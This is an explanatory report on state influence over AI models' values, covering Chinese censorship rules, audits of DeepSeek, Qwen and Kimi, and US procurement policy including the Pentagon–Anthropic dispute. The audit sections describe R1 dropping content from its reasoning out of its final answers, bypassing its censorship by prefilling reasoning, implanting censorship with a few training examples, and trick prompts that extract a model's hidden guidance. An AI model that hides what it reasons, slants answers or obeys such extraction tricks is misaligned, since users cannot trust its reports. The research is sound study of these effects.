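# How perceived state influence over an AI model's values affects foreign trust and adoption

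## What it means for a government to influence an AI model

Companies in the United States and China make most of the large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, that people in the rest of the world use. Each company is bound by the law and government of its home state, which has ways to affect what the company's models say. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, said in FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models* that if the policy succeeded in shaping American models, the country would lose international customers, who "won't want models shaped by a foreign government's whims". But Trump said at the signing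 that other countries did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models either, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Mittelsteadt's prediction depends on the models changing. He doubted that they would, because in his view technical efforts to contain bias had not worked so far. The prediction also rests on the unstated assumption that customers abroad would learn of the change, or at least believe it had happened. Testing it requires knowing what a government can alter in a model and who would notice.

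### How a model comes to have values

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to calculate the probability of each possible next word in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust these numbers until the model predicts well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. They then adjust the same numbers using example answers for the model to imitate, and after that using pairs of answers in which a human or another model has preferred one. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that this later training puts new habits and avoidances into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so nobody can simply remove them as if they were a filter over a neutral core, which is how people often picture them.

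Model values are the stable tendencies in what a model says, favours and refuses, set by training and by standing instructions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Value Drifts*. They asked each model 550 contested questions on eleven topics, collected five answers per question, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They treated the average probabilities as the model's value on that topic. For example, a model might score 0.3 for support, 0.6 for neutral and 0.1 for opposition on immigration.

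They then trained the same small base models on different public sets of example answers. When the examples were real chatbot conversations, a Llama model's neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38 within roughly the first tenth of the training run. With a synthetic set of task instructions, the same model's neutral score barely moved and its support score rose by 0.15. Subsequent training on preferred answers had less effect, mostly shifting scores by under 0.2, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual data take nearly the same stance. When the researchers built data with a sharp contrast between the two, preference training reshaped the model's values. They did not try to isolate pretraining's contribution.

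A company can also train a model using a written statement of the values it intends the model to have, so anyone who can edit the statement can influence the model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes such a statement, which it calls a constitution. It has Claude use the constitution to produce example answers and rank responses for training later models.

Training ends before the public sees the model, and the company then builds a product around it. Standing instructions, or system prompts, are text that the company adds to a conversation before the user types anything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company's models should rank conflicting instructions from OpenAI, outside developers and users. It also repeats OpenAI's pledge never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge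 matters because a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model.

Filters sit outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic between their own browsers and five Chinese chat services and found separate programs blocking the question, the web search or the finished answer. Some nearly complete answers reached the user's machine before the block took effect, so the model could answer, but the service withheld the result.

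### Where a government can act

A government can influence a model's training data without contacting any AI company, by publishing a great deal and suppressing other material. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of that part, to articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents naming particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. They then further trained Llama 2, a freely downloadable American model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

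State media also reaches models that search the web while composing an answer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) found that when models were given a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, their answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Among state-media pages in English web crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the increase in the later years came from independent public broadcasters blocking the crawlers. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of the Uyghur text. In a language with so little text online, a few outlets can supply much of the material available to a model.

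Governments can also influence what is left out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda, and cites a Latvian media regulator's restrictions on Russian state-controlled sites, which are binding across the European Union. A list of blocked addresses can miss much of this kind of material. Waight and colleagues traced only 12% of their matched documents to known government or news sites; the rest had spread elsewhere on the web.

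A government has to act through the company to change a model's later training, standing instructions or filters. The most open way to do this is by law, as in China, where the rules for generative AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values". Government purchasing appeals to the company's interests instead. Trump's order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but a participant in its drafting wrote in City Journal that it creates "powerful incentives" for developers to make models that serve the American interest. How much such incentives affect foreign users depends on whether the company sells everyone the same model. It may instead write special instructions for one customer or build a separate version, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit its public constitution.

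A security order can bar a company from supplying a model, or bar certain users from having it, and the government may keep its reasons secret. Informal pressure, such as a minister's phone call or a hint about a pending contract, may also be enough, and it leaves outsiders very little to examine.

### Data, access and behaviour exposure

Foreign users have three different things to fear from a home state, and they often go by the single name of distrust.

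Data exposure is the risk that the home state obtains what users send to a model. A dentist in Lisbon who pastes a patient's letter into a foreign chatbot for translation has put that letter on the company's computers, where the company's government may be able to demand it. The size of the risk depends on where the text ends up. Lin advises asking whether it is stored in the current conversation, in logs or in a separate database, who can open each, and how long the company keeps them.

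Access exposure is the risk that the home state has a model withdrawn from foreign users. It can harm users even if their data stays private and the model's answers are good. If a freight firm in Mombasa runs its customs paperwork through one model, and one morning the service rejects its account, its lorries are stuck at the gate. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop that Stanford researchers held that month with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch".

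Behaviour exposure is the risk that the home state changes what a model says or does for foreign users. For example, a pupil in Manila might ask for help with an essay on a disputed reef and get an answer that treats the home state's claim as settled because that government required it. The service works normally and the pupil has nothing to compare the answer with, so this is the hardest exposure for users to detect. Mittelsteadt's prediction concerns only this exposure.

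A government's influence over a model depends largely on how the model reaches its users. A hosted model runs on its supplier's or a cloud company's computers, and people use it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.

| How the model runs | Data exposure | Access exposure | Behaviour exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its supplier's computers | Remains | Remains | Remains, and the supplier can change the model at any time |
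| Open-weight, on a cloud company's computers outside the home state | Shifts to the cloud company's own government | For the home state, future versions only | Trained-in values remain; the cloud company sets instructions and filters |
| Open-weight, on the user's own computers | Gone, if the surrounding software sends nothing out | Future versions only | Trained-in values remain, but the user can retrain the model |

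The behaviour column is the least clear-cut. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) ran a small version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on a laptop. The model answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and, unlike the online service, gave information about President Xi Jinping. It refused to say whether Xi had done anything bad, but answered the same question about Trump. Running the model outside DeepSeek's online service removed some of the restrictions. The comparison is rough, however, because the small version was a different model, one of several Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

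A buyer who downloads a model still depends on its maker for the next version. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, describes Chinese firms selling foreign governments models together with the hardware to run them on site. Those governments host the system locally but remain dependent on Chinese technology.

### Influence, evidence and perception

Actual influence, evidence of influence and perceived influence can each occur without the others. A government may have altered a model without anyone knowing, or it may have left the model alone even though documents or rumour suggest it interfered.

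Waight and colleagues examined American chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time; on other questions they split about evenly. The team ran its audits in 2023 and 2024 and published in 2026, so people used these models for years without this evidence. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the core studies on current models and reports that the pattern holds. Text in Chinese might be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to the state, and the researchers acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone. But state control of the media explains the combined results better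 than any alternative offered. The researchers think the influence so far has been unintended. It also came from a state other than the model's home state, so checking where GPT-3.5 was made would not have revealed Beijing's influence.

Evidence of state influence can also appear before any influence has occurred. Trump's order was public on the day he signed it, before any company could have retrained a model in response, and rival companies could have quoted it to customers that same day. Test results can mislead too. Bhatia and colleagues produced two versions of one model that differed plainly on immigration solely because of the training examples they chose. Attributing a slant to a government therefore takes more evidence than the slant itself, such as a legal requirement, a leaked instruction or a comparison as careful as the one between languages.

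A chatbot's stated country of origin can affect how much people trust it, even when the underlying model is the same. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate with GPT-4o, which they introduced either as "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or as "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Neither introduction mentioned a government. The Chinese label slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's goodwill and integrity (by about a quarter of a standard deviation) but did not affect trust in its competence. The chatbot shifted opinions about equally under both names.

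### From state power to home-built models

The argument behind Mittelsteadt's prediction is a causal chain, though its later steps go beyond what he predicted. A government holds power over a model. People abroad see evidence of that power, or of its use, and come to distrust the model and use it less. Their governments exclude it from some or all uses, and their countries turn to alternatives they build or control themselves, an effort known as sovereign AI. Surveys measure how much people say they trust a model, whereas adoption is measured by users, downloads, traffic and purchases. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, as suggested by the people who distrusted ZhengheAI but were still persuaded by its arguments.

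One link can also occur without the others, or in a different order. A ban cuts use among people who never distrusted the model. A country may start building its own model without caring how foreign ones answer political questions. The Stanford memo traces the demand for sovereign AI mainly to fear of dependence and extraction and to the wish for AI that suits local conditions, while CSET adds national security, domestic industry and soft power. A new national model is therefore weak evidence that anyone disliked the values of foreign models.

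Changes in use have other possible causes, some of them large. In early 2025, a million tokens (fragments of words) of output cost $2.19 from DeepSeek's R1 and $60 from OpenAI's o1, according to Ablove and colleagues. A price gap that wide could raise a model's sales even as trust in it fell. According to the Stanford memo, the quality of American technology also naturally attracts users, though unpredictable US policy may offset that attraction. Availability matters too. Many Chinese services accept sign-ups only from phone numbers in a few countries, sometimes only mainland China, so low use elsewhere may mean that people could not register. General hostility to a country is the hardest of these causes to rule out, because it produces the same survey answers as distrust of state influence. Liu and colleagues showed that a country's name can trigger this hostility without any evidence.

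What people switch to can help distinguish these motives. Customers worried about their data would probably be content to run the same model on their own computers, and those worried about a cutoff would probably keep the model and line up a second supplier. Neither step is enough for customers worried about the model's behaviour, who will want to retrain or replace it. People who are simply hostile to the country would probably avoid all its models, downloaded or hosted, regardless of what its government has done to the models.

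## China: content rules for AI models and what tests of the models find

China has published its demands on AI models as law, so anyone can compare what the government requires with how the models behave.

### What the rules require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's list of national and civic virtues, and keep out content that, among other things, incites the overthrow of the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms "the nation's image". A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the fault (for instance, by training the model further) and report it to the authorities.

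A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator, and it needs this registration to enter the Chinese market. By November 2025 companies had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Inspectors can require a company to disclose where its training data came from and how workers labelled it, and regulators can order the company to suspend its service.

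The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, explains how to check an answer for socialist values, which the measures do not. It lists 31 risks, from privacy breaches to "harming the national image", and sets out how to test for them. According to CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, the standard grew out of a 2024 technical document that already included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

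Under the standard, a company first samples each source of training data, rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and filters the rest. It compiles at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. When it puts test questions to the model, at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a company cannot meet it by adding a filter to an unaltered model. Of all the standard's requirements, this one matters most to foreign users, because whatever training puts into the weights is still there when the model is used abroad.

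The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. According to a guide to the standard by Tech Jacks Solutions, the model must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions sampled from the first group. The second group has to cover subjects including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declined to discuss Chinese politics at all would fail. Its answers must also not harm the national image. A company trying to meet both requirements would probably end up with slanted answers more often than refusals.

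The standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions says it becomes mandatory in practice when regulators refer to it. CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts given the fierce competition among Chinese companies. The drafters include some of those companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud.

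Developers also treat the official line as something a good model should know. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and others advertise scores in the 80s or 90s on C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese knowledge tests that include questions on how to discuss the political system correctly.

### Whether the rules follow a model abroad

The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public. On that wording, a Chinese company that sold a model only in Brazil, or published its weights and offered no service at home, would not have to meet the content rules, though other Chinese laws would still apply. But DeepSeek and Alibaba serve the public at home, and a company that trains one model for everybody gives foreign users a model trained to meet the domestic rules. The standard also covers answers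 in foreign languages, because it requires test questions in every language the service supports, "such as Chinese and English".

In China, a service that runs on a phone or laptop must include keyword filters and download updates when it goes online. Someone abroad who downloads only the model's weights doesn't get these filters or updates. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* found no clear evidence of whether the Chinese government objects to how easily users can remove censorship from downloaded models.

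Setting an account's location outside China does not by itself lift the restrictions on hosted models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, using accounts set to New York. When questioned in simplified Chinese, all three kept to Beijing's narratives, and the testers saw censorship in real time. Questions in English might have produced different results.

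### Refusals, slanted answers and filters

A Chinese model can withhold information in three ways. It can refuse questions it was trained to decline. It can give a slanted answer that leaves out facts or repeats an official position. Or it can answer fully and a separate filter can block the answer, as in the services that Ablove and colleagues examined. Users notice refusals and usually notice filters. Slanted answers are harder to spot, and a test that counts only refusals will miss them.

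The broadest comparison, *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, tested models from China and elsewhere on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, but it should have stayed about the same if the Chinese models were simply weaker or built for a different market.

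In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured slant directly in three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The ratio does not show how often they did so, and the rate may still be low.

In December 2025 CAISI published a second evaluation, which covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The score is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with when asked about a subject. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal scores in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September, so these scores are not comparable with those from its September evaluation.

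CAISI's 2026 evaluations of newer Chinese models do not cover party alignment. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro on capability and cost, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added security and safeguards, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. Yet Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote in August 2026 that CAISI had found party alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. The December scores do not fit that claim. In Chinese, Kimi only matched a DeepSeek model from six months earlier, and CAISI still called the DeepSeek model the most censored it had tested. CAISI found Kimi relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

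### Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, so researchers could look for content that appeared in those steps but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed. They asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own programming interface, to comment on each as a social issue in China.

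Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), key words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the final answer. Law enforcement, politics and history were the most affected subjects. These omissions did not occur for environmental or technological topics, or for 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

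Counting key words is crude because an answer could discuss a protest in other words and count as suppressed, or name the protest, recite the official line and count as fine. The researchers therefore also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "objective" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. This comparison has two weaknesses. V3 comes from the same company and is subject to the same rules. It may also have simply commented on R1's reasoning, which could explain why words like "objective" and "dimension" top the list of those missing from R1's answers.

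The reasoning is not neutral either. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found reminders in R1's reasoning to convey the One China principle accurately. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a state-linked research institute, and the company Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of content risk. If developers respond by training the reasoning to avoid such material, later audits of the reasoning will find less of it, even if the answers stay the same.

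### What R1dacted found across models and languages

For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gathered candidate prompts from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock passage favourable to China. It refused outright in the other 2.7%. One would expect this pattern under a standard that penalises refusing too much.

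The team then ran the same prompts in other languages and on other models.

| Model | Censored answers to the same 10,030 prompts |
|---|---|
| R1, in English | 100%, because the researchers chose the prompts that way |
| R1, in Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, in Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, in Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's output | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 13 clear refusals |

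The questions were picked because R1 failed them, which makes R1 look more censored and every other model less so. The table therefore cannot show that QwQ is freer overall, and the QwQ figure counts only refusals, not slanted answers. The team tested R1 more fairly with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and two-thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, the subject it censored least.

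Much of the difference between these rates and Qiu and colleagues' 1.9% and 11.1% comes from what each team counted. A stock passage on Taiwan passes a key-word test because it mentions Taiwan, but it fails the R1dacted test. The wording of the prompts probably matters too, since Qiu and colleagues asked for a comment on a social issue and Naseh and colleagues asked direct questions. When Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise or translate censored articles, they saw no censorship.

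The variation by language probably reflects which languages developers focused on in training. Naseh and colleagues suggest this for R1, and it would also explain Kimi's low scores in Spanish and Arabic. The pattern also extends beyond questions about China. The Washington think tank CEPA reports that when Estonian testers asked DeepSeek about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, it gave a vague reply and added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

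Companies also differ in how much they restrict answers through the model itself and how much through a separate filter. QwQ answered nearly everything when the researchers ran it themselves, but was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. R1's restrictions were in its weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that results could differ on the developer's service.

Models built from Chinese ones inherit the restrictions unevenly. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some models Japanese companies had retrained from Chinese originals kept Chinese political positions. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers struggled to remove such political guidance. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that a Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen repeats Beijing's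 narratives about China and softens criticism of Uganda's government. By contrast, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged "internment-type facilities".

One possible reason is that the Japanese and Ugandan developers started from the Chinese weights themselves. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, and if few of those answers concern politics, little of the slant may carry over. Developers can also remove the slant deliberately. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts, and the retrained model censored none of the 10,030. It may have lost some accuracy, since two OpenAI models acting as judges more often preferred the facts in answers that Naseh and colleagues had coaxed out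 of the original R1.

### The Taiwan benchmark

In February 2026, Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. A model passed a question if it avoided Beijing's phrases, answered without evading the question, and acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored ten out of ten in both languages, while DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero in both. DeepSeek Chat scored five in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that results like this, with a lower score in English, point to deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners.

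Ten questions cannot support that conclusion. DeepSeek Chat's gap comes from four questions that it passed in Chinese and failed in English. Ko reports the gap as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but uses an approximation meant for larger samples. If each of the four questions had been equally likely to favor either language, all four would have favored the same one one time in eight. Two other Chinese models did worse in English by one question, two showed no difference, and one did slightly better in English. Ko also counts 15 of the 17 models as biased by language, although five gave matching results in both languages.

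A low score does not prove Chinese influence, because a model could miss the pass mark by describing Taiwan's status as disputed and saying no more, without repeating anything from Beijing. Mistral Large 3, a French model, scored four and three, below the five and six of MiniMax M2, a Chinese model. Ko did most of the scoring, with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the tested models, as research assistant. The study acknowledges most of these limits. The zeros for R1 and Qwen3 Max are still informative because they are so extreme and because the answers contained the official phrases.

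### Does a slanted answer prove state direction?

Training data could produce a slant without anyone intending it. Waight and colleagues found that American models were more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among them. A slant in Chinese answers is therefore poor evidence that a government instructed the company, though it may reflect the state's control of the media.

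Training data explains R1's behaviour much less well. Ordinary web text would not teach a model to drop its reasoning and recite a set passage in English. Naseh and colleagues also found that they could undo most of this behaviour by starting R1's reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking". R1 then reasoned and answered 97.86% of the prompts. So R1 had learned enough to discuss these subjects, and had learned separately to avoid them.

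A model can learn such a habit from a few examples. The same researchers added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. It then censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. This result makes later training by DeepSeek the most likely source of R1's behaviour. It also suggests that a developer who trains a model on another Chinese model's answers could pass on the habit by accident.

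Company caution is harder to separate from state direction, because a company that censors for fear of suspension is still responding to the state. The rules list forbidden categories and leave each company to write its own questions, keywords and model answers. A company that could lose its home market has good reason to forbid more than the regulator would. That would help explain why models differ so much under the same law, even from one DeepSeek model to another.

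The evidence for a campaign aimed at foreigners is much weaker. The strongest hint comes from China Media Project, which used trick prompts to make Qwen3 list its guidance for answering questions about countries' reputations. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), the list included "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world", whereas answers about other countries were to be "neutral and objective". Models can invent instructions when pressed, and even a real list would not show who had asked for it. The simpler explanation is that companies train a model to meet China's content rules and then offer the same model abroad. Foreign users get the slanted answer either way, so behaviour exposure exists even without a plan to influence them.

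### Whether Western limits are comparable

American models also refuse some requests, as users who like Chinese models often point out. ChinaFile quotes complaints that OpenAI's chatbots will not recite copyrighted lyrics or summarise novels that mention suicide. Yaqiu Wang, a free-expression fellow at the University of Chicago, calls the comparison "a well-worn false equivalence". She argues that American limits mostly serve safety and are in principle open to public debate, while China's come from the state and allow no appeal.

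Before building their own prompt set for R1dacted, Naseh and colleagues tried an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, often because the request was harmful regardless of its politics, so refusals on that set can't all be counted as Chinese censorship. But none of the three American models the team tested treated the 10,030 prompts it went on to collect as unsafe. On those prompts, R1 mostly withheld information about China's foreign relations, Taiwan and the party.

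Unlike refusal counts, China's written rules can settle Wang's point about intent, because they list protecting the socialist system and the national image as goals. The 2023 measures let users report a service that breaks the content rules, but they contain no procedure for challenging the rules themselves.

Wang also argues that political censorship distorts training data and so damages a model's answers on other subjects. The evidence for this is limited. CEIAS cites a study that found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism, which shows that political slant can spread to other subjects but not that the answers get worse in general. Wang's contrast with the United States depends on American companies choosing their own limits, and it weakens if Washington uses its power as a customer to change those limits.

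## The United States: purchasing rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, the US government has tried to change the limits companies set on their AI models. Its July 2025 order sets political conditions on the models that federal agencies buy. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and excluded Claude from its systems when the company refused. Neither action targeted users abroad, but both could affect them if a company sells them the same model it sells to the US government.

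### The July 2025 order and the budget office's memo

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

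That exception makes the neutrality principle much easier to meet. The order lets suppliers be open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so a company that documented a slant but left it in place might still qualify.

The order covers only federal purchases and allows exceptions for national security systems. If a supplier breaches the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

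The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued the detailed instructions in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04). The memo applies to any language model that an agency buys, whatever its intended use. It exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences. It also exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the same rules to them. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

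Every supplier must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. This is probably little extra work for a large developer, which writes most of these documents for other customers anyway. An agency that wants more can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. OMB tells agencies not to demand the model's weights if they can avoid it.

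Agencies can also ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the supplier changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. Under that wording, a supplier would have to report changes it made to comply with Chinese, EU or Californian rules. A foreign ministry worried about American influence could ask the same supplier what it had changed for the US government.

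Most of this information comes from the suppliers themselves. Hickok (2026), in the online journal Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

### The purchasing agency's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has turned the order into contract language. Its first draft in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered much more than political neutrality. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It also banned foreign AI systems and components.

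Under the draft, the rule on refusals would not have required a supplier to retrain its model or change its weights. The supplier would have had to remove contract terms, instructions and filters that restricted the government's use of the model, but could have left in place refusals that came from training.

Industry objected, and GSA published a much milder draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two drafts, describes most of the changes below.

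| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | Only the work that the contract defines |
| Supplier's own limits | The system must not refuse because of them | The licence covers only commercially available features |
| Foreign models | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of models from US companies free of foreign control; incidental foreign parts allowed |
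| Ideological neutrality | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, without the reference to DEI |
| Costs if GSA ends the contract over neutrality | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Supplier pays up to a cap, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the fault |

The June draft kept the neutrality principles, and companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to it, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

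GSA then issued a third version, which took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" a model to put accuracy and objectivity first when users want facts or analysis.

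The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that worries some critics, and can now suspend a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier dealt with the problem. The clause also overrides any conflicting supplier policies or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

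Although the phrase is gone from most of the clause, the order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles, as Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, points out in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). She still welcomed the change, and thinks it reflects how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

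The Pentagon demanded "any lawful" use before the term appeared in GSA's March draft. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude: "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

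On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. GSA issued its first draft clause the same day (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). By then the dispute had spread beyond the Pentagon. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

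Anthropic challenged Claude's exclusion in court. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk, whether the department or its contractors used it.

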